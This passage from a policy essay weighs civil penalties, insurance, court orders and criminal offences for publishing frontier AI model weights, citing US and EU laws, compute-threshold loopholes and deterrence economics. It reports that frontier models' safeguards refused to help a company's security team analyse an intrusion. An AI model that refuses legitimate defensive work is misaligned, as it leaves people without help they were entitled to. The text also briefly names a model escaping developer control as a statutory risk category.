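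The calculation assumes that a release this risky was certain to cause one such accident. If the chance was only one in four, the developer would pay nothing three times out of four, so the court would have to award $4 billion for the developer's expected cost to be $1 billion. The award also depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster. If the plaintiff's expert puts it at 1 in 100 and the developer's expert puts it at 1 in 100,000, the basic award would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. A jury would have little evidence for choosing between them, because the disaster did not happen.

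The award may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the basic award here is ten times. The Court has sometimes compared the award with potential rather than actual harm, which would help the plaintiff. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and a $1 trillion loss would fall mostly on such people. A statute that directed part of the award to the public treasury might be easier to defend, though the Court has not decided that question.

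Compulsory insurance would apply before a release. An insurer that might have to pay for a model's misuse would want to see the test results, and it could charge more for an open-weight release than for a closed service, or refuse to cover it. A developer without a policy could not lawfully release the model. However, California and New York bar insurers from covering punitive damages, so insurance there would cover only compensatory damages unless legislators changed that rule.

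If criminals used published weights to attack a hospital, strict liability would spare the hospital from having to prove that the developer was careless. But the developer would still argue that the criminals caused the harm, and courts often accept that defence when a stranger commits a deliberate crime. A statute could rule out the defence for misuse that the developer should have anticipated. It could also specify whether a company must pay when someone steals or leaks its weights. Having to pay would give companies a strong reason to guard them.

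### Limits of liability and insurance

In October 2025, Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argued that liability and insurance alone cannot ensure AI safety. They said that causation is hard to prove, insurers lack data, and losses could exceed what any company is worth.

Causation is especially hard to prove for open weights. When a customer misuses a closed model, the developer may have a record of the conversation. The developer has no such record if someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer, and that person may have altered the model or combined it with others. Even if police seize the computer, the developer can argue that the user would have caused the same harm with a rival's model or a textbook. A company that publishes its weights may therefore be harder to sue successfully than one that keeps control of them, even though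 its release is harder to correct.

Insurers set prices from past claims. They have records of millions of car accidents but none of an AI catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Each new model also differs from the models behind any existing claims. Some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If legislators required insurance that nobody would sell, they would in effect ban releases, including harmless ones.

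A company also cannot lose more than it has. If it is worth $50 billion, a $50 billion judgment and a $1 trillion judgment would both bankrupt it, so the larger one gives it no more reason to be careful. Nuclear power shows the limits of compulsory insurance. The Price-Anderson Act requires the operator of each large US reactor to carry about $500 million of cover and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The total is roughly $16 billion, under 2% of a $1 trillion loss, and victims would depend on Congress for compensation beyond that.

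These objections apply most strongly to relying on lawsuits after a catastrophe. Weil's proposed punitive damages partly address the bankruptcy objection, but only if smaller accidents happen first and someone sues over them, and they don't solve the problems with causation and pricing. Regulatory fines avoid most of these problems because a regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test without proving that anyone was hurt.

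### What legislators have chosen

Legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen civil penalties for breaches of disclosure and safety duties, rather than for releasing model weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It exempts universities' academic research and gives private citizens no right to sue. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

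The version of the New York law that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Publishing dangerous weights could have broken that rule. The amended version drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* appeared in June 2026.

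The European Union's AI Act sets much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose models under Article 101. Article 99, which national authorities mostly enforce, covers AI systems and the businesses that supply or use them. A company that publishes a very capable open model would therefore deal mainly with Article 101. The company's duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

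The US House bill comes closest to regulating the release of weights directly. It lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and a public report. A developer that published weights without the report could face a daily fine, but the release itself would be lawful unless the Commerce Secretary had issued an emergency order against it. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. A section-by-section summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, confirms that wilful violations would be criminal.

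| Measure | Maximum civil penalty | Is publishing weights itself a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, unless the Commission has restricted the model |
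| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading information (the higher figure, or the lower for small companies) | No |
| FRONTIER Act, disclosure and audit duties | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register | No, but it can require a risk report |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | Yes, if the order forbids it |
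| Senate draft, September 2026 | No published figure | Only if the government had blocked the release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No published figure | Only if a judge had blocked the release |

The American state fines are too small to support the argument that financial penalties are enough. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns New York's $3 million maximum in about 80 minutes. A company with less than $500 million in revenue would not face the main fines in either state, even if investors had given it enough to train a frontier model. Europe's 3% fine is a stronger deterrent. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day would come to $3.65 billion over a year if a court agrees that a violation continues for as long as the weights stay online.

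New York's and California's laws also require a developer to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Early reports give investigators a better chance of seizing a stolen copy before the thief shares it.

Two Senate efforts have gone less far. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make companies submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, with steep daily fines for those that refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A separate group, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, spent September 2026 negotiating a duty of care to prevent catastrophes. Under plans described in Reuters' *US senators weigh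 requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The Democrats' victories in the November elections have improved the prospects for stricter rules. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep more protective laws, but she had not published the full text by month's end, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has also drafted a CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. That would suit a case like Weil's clinical trial better than one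 in which someone uses a downloaded model to commit a crime. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cautions that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and that President Trump can veto them.

### Blocking a release in advance

Fines and prison sentences both come after the weights are public, so either can only deter a release. Advocates of criminal penalties raise this objection against fines, but it applies equally to prison. If the threat of punishment has not deterred a developer, only a measure that takes effect before the release can stop it, such as compulsory insurance or an order against the release, and such an order does not require a new crime.

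The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure is designed to be fast. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order, effective as soon as the developer received it, after a preliminary decision that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would normally have a chance to respond first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger left no time. If the developer asked for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

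The Attorney General could also ask that court for an injunction if someone was about to violate an order. The judge would have to grant it even without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The injunction would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer release the weights. It would probably not bind a leaker who acted against the developer's wishes, because he would not be acting in concert with the developer.

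Anthropic's draft would involve a judge earlier. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask the Washington court to suspend a model, and no other agency could act. The harm threshold is similar, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says the independent evaluators who examine each model would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate negotiators were also considering a power to block releases that could be challenged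 in federal court.

Requiring a judge's approval protects developers against mistaken or politically motivated orders. Anthropic had some reason to want that protection after the Commerce Department's letter in June. But approval takes time, and delay matters more for weights than for a service, because a company can still switch off a service when the judge rules. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, which would reduce the delay if Commerce had its evidence ready.

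Whoever makes the decision has to know about a release beforehand. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so officials might not learn of an open-weight release until the weights are available to download. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would probably learn of a release sooner, but only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to give notice of an open-weight release, perhaps 30 days ahead, and fining those that did not.

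A developer might also argue that the harm from a release is not "imminent", because a criminal would need months to remove the model's safeguards and plan an attack. By then an order would be useless. A statute could avoid this argument by letting the court treat the release itself as imminent harm when the weights could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe.

A court order also brings back the threat of jail, because disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. Judges often use civil contempt to make people comply, for instance by fining or jailing them until they do, but that is pointless once the weights are public. Criminal contempt would still be available, since it punishes past defiance, and it can carry a prison sentence. A system built on fines and court orders would therefore still allow prison for a developer who deliberately published weights that a judge had told it to withhold,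 but not for one who published a model that no court or official had forbidden.

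## The case that a criminal offence would harm research

People who oppose a criminal offence for the sake of research object to a standing offence, which would apply to anyone who released weights above a threshold without a permit, even if no official had warned them. They expect careful people to give up lawful work to avoid the risk of prosecution, which lawyers call a chilling effect. They can still accept jailing a developer who defies a court order.

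### Criminal law as a last resort

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Douglas Husak, a philosopher of law at Rutgers University, argues that people have a right not to be punished, so a legislature needs a better reason to create a crime than to create an ordinary rule. In his view, a crime should address a nontrivial harm or evil, the conduct should be wrong, and the offender should deserve the punishment. The law should also directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary.

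An offence of publishing weights would pass some of these tests more easily than others. Helping strangers build a biological weapon is a grave harm, and the state has a substantial interest in preventing it. But posting a model is usually lawful, and someone who posts one trained with slightly more computation than the law allows may not have endangered anyone. Whether the offence passes the test of necessity depends on how well fines, insurance and court orders would work instead.

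Husak examined the last-resort principle in a 2004 article. He thought that a theory of criminal law should probably include it, but warned that it would disappoint anyone hoping for fundamental reform from it. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an adequate substitute for a criminal offence. Someone who thinks a leaker deserves public condemnation will not accept a fine as equivalent, however large.

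A related complaint is about crimes that agencies define through regulations. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, says that federal regulations run to more than 175,000 pages and that probably nobody, including the Justice Department, knows how many crimes they contain. Under the order, prosecutors should generally avoid strict-liability regulatory offences and focus on people who know what a rule forbids and choose to break it. Agencies must list their criminal offences and the state of mind each requires.

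A permit system for weights would raise the same problem if Congress made it a crime to break rules that the Commerce Department had yet to write. A researcher would have to keep track of the regulations and every amendment to know what could send her to prison. However, the order exempts enforcement of national security and defence laws, and Congress might well classify a weights offence under national security or defence.

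### What researchers do with open weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine the calculations that produce an answer, retrain the model to see what changes, and repeat the experiment years later on the same file. A customer of a closed model sees only its answers, and can't repeat an experiment on it once the company has altered or withdrawn it.

In 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* warned that a ban on releasing some or all advanced open models would make it harder for researchers, regulators and others to learn about the technology, and would cut off evidence the government needed to decide whether a ban was justified. The agency did not rule out restricting later models but wanted "significant evidence of risk" first. It based its judgment on the models of 2024, and developers have released far more capable ones since.

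The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models a year later. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* describes them as "essential for academic research" because rigorous experiments often need a model's weights and training data. The plan leaves the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. When the company's security team asked frontier models to help analyse the intrusion, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team completed its analysis by running an open model from China, GLM-5.2, on Hugging Face's own machines. The institute wants American laboratories to publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

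These sources show that researchers need good open models, but not that they need every frontier model. An offence limited to models that had failed an evaluation would leave them plenty to work with. People who study how to make the most dangerous models safer would lose the most. NTIA suggested "structured access" for researchers, who would work with a model under conditions that the developer or the government sets. That would allow some experiments, but the developer could refuse an applicant whose findings might embarrass it.

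American researchers could also turn to foreign models. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. Researchers could still use Qwen if the offence applied only to American developers. Extending it to anyone who modifies and reposts models would restrict researchers more and could cover thousands of people who have never trained a frontier model.

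### SB 1047's perjury clause

Early versions of California's SB 1047 required developers to certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury. *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, warned that officials might decide arbitrarily which mistakes were honest and jail people for up to four years. It predicted that developers would take fewer risks and that some would avoid open-source projects.

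California's perjury law is narrower than this warning suggests. A prosecutor has to prove that the person wilfully stated something important as true while knowing it was false. An engineer who tested a model honestly and certified it without noticing a flaw would not be guilty. But investigators usually have to rely on emails and test results to infer what someone knew, and a message such as "I'm still uneasy about this one" could look damaging after an accident. Engineers might stop writing such messages, and a company might struggle to find anyone willing to sign the certificate.

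In August 2024, legislators replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties for false statements. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that the bill no longer contained any criminal penalties. Many opponents continued to oppose the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

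The clause never took effect, so nobody can know how much research it would have discouraged. Critics feared prison for honest mistakes, even though the clause punished only deliberate falsehoods. Requiring proof of guilty knowledge may therefore do little to reassure people with no experience of criminal prosecution.

### Evidence from other fields

The United States has never made it a crime to publish model weights, so no study has measured the effect of such a law on research. The closest evidence comes from scientists who worked under laws on military technology, dangerous pathogens and foreign ties.

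John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on an Air Force project to guide drones. Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* reports that a jury convicted him on all 18 counts after he let research assistants from China and Iran see restricted data. It was the first time prosecutors had used the arms-export law over data, rather than hardware, in a university. Roth testified that he did not believe he had broken the law. According to Air Force investigators' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, he also took controlled documents to China and asked the Chinese assistant to email material to a professor Roth was visiting. A judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

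Roth argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the technology was on the Munitions List, the government's catalogue of controlled military items. The appeals court required proof only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, according to the Export Law Blog. It also upheld the trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury on ignorance of the law as a separate defence, according to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011). The university's export-control officer had warned Roth about the project, which made his ignorance hard to believe.

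Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI investigated, and Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed them, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the charges about plague samples, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three were for sending a package of samples to Tanzania without the required licence and with a misleading label, and the other 44 concerned his handling of research money. He received two years in prison.

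Both cases show that prosecutors will pursue a professor over conduct that colleagues might see as a paperwork breach, and that a jury may convict. Butler's case also supports the worry that people will hesitate to report a loss if the report could start a criminal investigation. But neither case shows how many other scientists changed their work. Roth's case also differs from most AI research because he had a military contract and a specific warning, and Butler's convictions were mostly about money.

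*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares the numbers of papers, authors and collaborations on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. The laws required laboratories to register and vet their staff, and made unlawful possession punishable by prison. The team expected damage but found that the field grew overall, with more organizations taking part. However, authors left at a higher rate than before, and the team did not see this among researchers working on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the new controls.

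The largest change was in cost. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that all the scientists she interviewed complained of paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. Laboratories also had to pay for guards and cameras. An Army virologist said that her clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that clearance later came to take six to nine months.

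Some of the extra cost probably had other causes. Federal funding for the field rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and new money can go into buildings and equipment for years before it produces papers. The study also can't separate the effect of the threat of prison from that of the security and paperwork requirements, since a licence backed only by fines might have required the same guards and forms.

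According to the paper's abstract, joint work with foreigners grew for Ebola and shrank only for anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. The decline therefore occurred in some of the safer anthrax research, as one would expect if people were avoiding legal trouble rather than danger. Grant, however, reports in the press that American laboratories working on either organism collaborated less with foreign ones. *Pathogen Security* cites a related warning from Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two infectious-disease researchers, that such rules could hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

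Fear of prosecution is easier to see in a survey. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 people who planned to avoid grants, 84% gave fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures as a reason.

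The survey did not use a random sample. The researchers conducted it for an advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, and they caution that frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond and may have overstated their fears. Two similar surveys gave consistent results. The respondents also had reasons for fear besides the law. In the past year, 83% had received insults outside work, and many believed investigators were singling them out for their ancestry. A law on model weights would not necessarily produce the same feeling of persecution, though one aimed at transfers to China might.

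Evidence of what scientists did is thinner. A brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, reports that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018. But the number returning to China had been climbing for years before the initiative, partly because Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after the National Institutes of Health began its investigations, scholars with earlier Chinese collaborations published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research. Two had lost their federal funding for several years, so part of the decline came from sanctions rather than fear of them.

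### Uncertainty about which models are covered

Many researchers would know whether they held a pathogen on the government's list, but it is harder to tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, because nobody can determine the amount of training computation from the weights. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several ways to build a more capable model without clearly exceeding the threshold. They support thresholds and want to close these loopholes, mainly to stop developers from evading regulation, but the same loopholes would also leave honest people unsure whether they were committing a crime.

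Fine-tuning is the simplest example. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 9 × 10^25 to train. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but whether the fine-tuned model crosses the threshold depends on how the statute counts compute. The EU's rules probably add the two amounts. SB 1047 apparently would not have, because it counted fine-tuning only when the original model already exceeded the threshold. Under the bill, the original model also had to have cost more than $100 million to train, which someone who downloads the model cannot reliably check.

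Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. They reason that a real gain in capability should reduce the model's prediction error on new text by at least 2%, since smaller changes could be noise. Under a published formula relating computation to error, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original computation, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. In the example, the developer added 22%, so the fine-tuning would count. Had it added 1.2 × 10^25, or 13%, the total would still exceed 10^26 but the fine-tuning would not count.

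The rule would protect most hobbyists who start with a model below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, well under the 15% limit, which would be $15 million for a $100 million run. But the limit applies to all fine-tuning combined, so a developer who adds 5% to a model that others have already modified would need to know how much computation the others used. The paper also cites research in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation greatly improved a model, so a dangerous change could fall below the limit.

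Distillation creates a different problem, because a small "student" model trained on the answers of a larger "teacher" can do much of what the teacher does with far less computation of its own. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating the student whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold, or dividing the threshold by about ten for distilled models. Either rule would work for a company that distils its own flagship, but would be much harder on an academic who trains a model on web text or a public dataset, which may include unlabelled text written by a frontier model.

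People can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Suppose two teams each start with the same 9 × 10^25 FLOP model, add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, and post the results. A student who merges them could add the two totals and get 1.86 × 10^26, well over the threshold, or count the shared original once and get 9.6 × 10^25, just under it. Legislators would have to choose a counting method, and the student would have to know that the two models had the same origin.

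Extra computation during use is the hardest to fit into an offence of publishing weights. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates many attempts and selects the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request can match one trained with about 100 times more computation, and they recommend counting the excess towards the threshold. A company that runs its own service can track this excess, but someone who publishes weights can't, because other people will decide how much computation to use. If the excess counted, the same upload could be lawful or criminal depending on how others later ran the model.

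Officials can accept some of this uncertainty when crossing a threshold leads only to a report or a safety test, since an engineer who files an unnecessary report loses only a few hours. If crossing it could lead to prison, careful people will not release anything near it. Severe uncertainty might also make the statute unconstitutionally vague.

### Drafting a narrower offence

Supporters of an offence can reply that good drafting would remove most of these problems. The simplest protection is to require knowledge. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a man knew his rifle could fire automatically, which made it an illegal machine gun, even though the statute did not mention knowledge. The Court gave weight to the possible 10-year sentence and to the number of people who own guns lawfully. By the same reasoning, someone who honestly believed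 that a model fell below the threshold would have a defence, unless Congress clearly ruled it out.

"Knowingly" usually requires knowledge of the facts, not the law, so a person who knew how much computation was used to train a model but had never heard of the permit could still be guilty. Requiring wilfulness would generally protect him. For most federal crimes, wilfulness means that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know which statute he was breaking, as in Roth's case. In tax cases, the Supreme Court requires knowledge of the specific legal duty because the tax code is so complicated. Congress could write that stricter test into a weights offence if the rules on fine-tuning and distillation became equally complicated.

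A public list of covered models would help with proof and fairness. A student could look up a model before working on it, and a repository such as Hugging Face could put a warning on the model's page. The list would have to cover altered versions by describing their origin. A digital fingerprint of the original file would not be enough, because changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. Listing also works less well for new models. If the government learned of a model only when its developer published it, the most important release would happen before the model was listed.

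An agency could give binding answers in advance in doubtful cases. The Justice Department has a similar process for the foreign-bribery law. A company can describe a planned transaction, and the department must reply within 30 days of receiving a complete request. A favourable reply creates a presumption that the transaction is legal. Companies have made few requests, perhaps because they dislike telling prosecutors about their doubts. AI researchers might be more willing to ask a technical agency, but the number of requests could overwhelm it. Pistillo and Villalobos count more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face alone. A statute could treat silence after 30 days as permission, which would protect researchers from delay but risk letting a dangerous model through.

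A research exemption could follow the Justice Department's 2022 policy on computer hacking. Under the policy, federal prosecutors should decline to charge people who access a computer solely for good-faith security research, provided they try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. It also does not change the hacking statute, bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. Congress could give AI researchers firmer protection by writing the exemption into the offence.

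The analogy is limited, however, because a security researcher can test a computer and report the flaw privately, whereas someone who posts weights for other scientists also posts them for criminals. An exemption could safely cover running a model, altering it and sharing it with named colleagues who store it securely. If it also covered public posting, almost anyone could claim to be doing research. Scientists who publish their models so that strangers can check their results would therefore get the least help from the exemption.

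Even a well-drafted offence could frighten people who would never be guilty of it. The main federal false-statements offence already requires a knowing and wilful falsehood, yet in the survey by Xie and colleagues, most of the scientists who planned to avoid grants feared liability for mistakes. Some may have had civil claims or losing their jobs in mind, but a criminal investigation can also harm people who are never convicted. After federal agents arrested the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

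### Three cases

Two versions of a hypothetical statute show why the fault element matters. Both make it a crime to give anyone the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or of a model derived from one, without a federal permit. The first version imposes strict liability, while the second requires the person to know both that the model is covered and that releasing it is illegal. The first is harsher than the 2024 Senate bill and the FRONTIER Act, which both require some degree of fault.

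| Person | Strict liability | Wilfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A student downloads a model, fine-tunes it and posts the result | Guilty if the original exceeded the threshold, even if its page gave no training figure | Not guilty unless she knew that the law covered it and forbade posting it |
| An academic with lawful access to a closed model sends the weights to a co-author abroad | Guilty, even if he reasonably believed that the project's approval covered the transfer | Guilty if he understood that he needed a permit and sent them anyway |
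| An employee posts an employer's secret model because he thinks everyone should have it | Guilty | Usually guilty, unless he did not know the model was covered or thought the release broke only company rules |

The student is the strongest example for opponents of a strict offence. She published a model without a licence, but she could not have discovered that she needed one. The threat of prison can only make her stop posting models, including harmless ones, because she can't be more careful about a fact she has no way to learn. Requiring wilfulness would protect her at trial, and a public list would let her check beforehand. If she found the model on the list and posted it anyway, most people would find a penalty easier to accept, though a fine might be enough for a first offence if she meant no harm.

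The academic's case is harder, because he could still be convicted under the wilfulness version after an ordinary lapse of judgment. If his university had told him that the co-author needed separate approval, he could hardly claim ignorance, and a prosecutor could use the warning against him, as in Roth's case. Universities would probably respond by requiring staff to ask permission for every transfer, and some would ban transfers abroad. An exemption for approved institutions would preserve much of this work. The statute could also exclude weights that are already public, since sending another copy to one colleague adds little danger, and he would then need no permit to share them.

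The employee differs from the student and the academic because he knows that the model is secret and that his employer has forbidden its release. Existing trade-secret law may not cover him, but a wilful-disclosure offence would, with little risk to ordinary research. Congress would still need to protect an employee who gives evidence about a dangerous model to a regulator in confidence. It could also limit the offence to secret weights, which would exclude the student who fine-tunes a public model. The employee could still claim that he knew he was breaking his contract but not the law. That claim would be hard to believe if the company's systems required each employee to acknowledge a short notice before gaining access to the weights.

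## Whether prison deters people who cannot pay damages

An employee who posts a frontier model's weights could cause more harm than he could pay for in several lifetimes. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court would order "judgment-proof." The threat of prison can still deter him, but how much depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that people with few assets take too many risks and too few precautions because they cannot lose more than they have. In its example, someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were one of $30,000.

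A fine has the same limit as a damages award. According to Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything he owns, especially if he has a good chance of escaping it. Prison gives him something else to lose. In the simplest economic model, the threat of punishment deters a person when

p × (w + D) > b,

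where

- p is the chance of punishment;
- w is the wealth that a court can take from him;
- D is what he would pay today to avoid the prison sentence;
- b is what the release is worth to him.

Suppose that a buyer offers an engineer $500,000 for a copy of his employer's weights, and that the engineer has $200,000 in savings and would pay $150,000 to avoid each year in prison. Fines and damages cannot deter him if they reach only his savings, because even if punishment were certain, he would lose $200,000 and gain $500,000.

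Prison can deter him if the chance of punishment is high enough. At 50%, he must stand to lose more than $1 million for his expected loss to exceed $500,000. He has $200,000 in savings to lose, so prison must account for the other $800,000, which takes 5.3 years at $150,000 a year. The table gives the sentence needed at other probabilities. Its last column assumes that he discounts future losses by 10% a year, because people tend to care less about later losses.

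| Chance of punishment | Total loss needed to deter him | Sentence needed without discounting | Sentence needed with 10% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | $1 million | 5.3 years | 8 years |
| 30% | $1.67 million | 9.8 years | 40 years |
| 10% | $5 million | 32 years | No sentence is long enough |

Discounting limits how much he can lose from a prison sentence, however long it is. At a 10% discount rate, even an endless sentence, valued at $150,000 a year, is equivalent to losing $150,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1.5 million today. Including his savings, the most he can lose is $1.7 million. If the chance of punishment is below about 29%, no sentence will deter him.

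The results also depend on how much he wants to avoid prison. If he would pay $500,000 to avoid each year, a sentence of less than two years would deter him at a 50% chance of punishment, even with discounting. At a 10% chance, the sentence would still have to be about 34 years.

### Taking money before adding prison

The model does not support prison as a substitute for fines. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, Shavell (2003) objects to prison mainly because the state has to build and staff it, and the prisoner stops working and suffers, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, recommend using the fine to its maximum before adding any prison term. If a court left the engineer his savings, the undiscounted sentence needed to deter him at a 50%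 chance of punishment would rise from 5.3 years to 6.7.

If investigators find the $500,000 payment, a court may be able to confiscate it as well as his savings, for a total loss of $700,000. That is still not enough to deter him at a 50% chance of punishment, but it reduces the undiscounted sentence needed to two years. Confiscation works less well if the buyer paid in untraceable cryptocurrency, and it does not work at all on someone who leaked the weights for free.

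Payment could also come from the engineer's future wages. Federal law generally lets creditors take up to a quarter of a debtor's take-home pay, and bankruptcy does not cancel criminal restitution. If the engineer kept earning $200,000 a year after tax, creditors could take $50,000 a year. Over 20 years, at a 10% discount rate, those payments would be worth about $426,000 today. But he would probably earn less, because few companies would give him access to valuable files again.

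Many employees of frontier laboratories are far richer than this engineer because they are paid partly in shares. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that a former engineer had copied confidential files after selling about $7 million of its shares. An engineer with $5 million and a 50% chance of losing it all in damages would have an expected loss of $2.5 million, so damages alone could deter him from selling model weights for $500,000. The judgment-proof argument therefore applies better to junior staff, contractors and employees of a laboratory's customers than to its senior researchers.

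### Companies with too little to lose

A company that publishes its own weights without a required licence usually does so under its own name, so the government knows whom to punish. A fine larger than the company's expected profit can deter it without the threat of prison, provided that the company can pay and its executives act in its interest.

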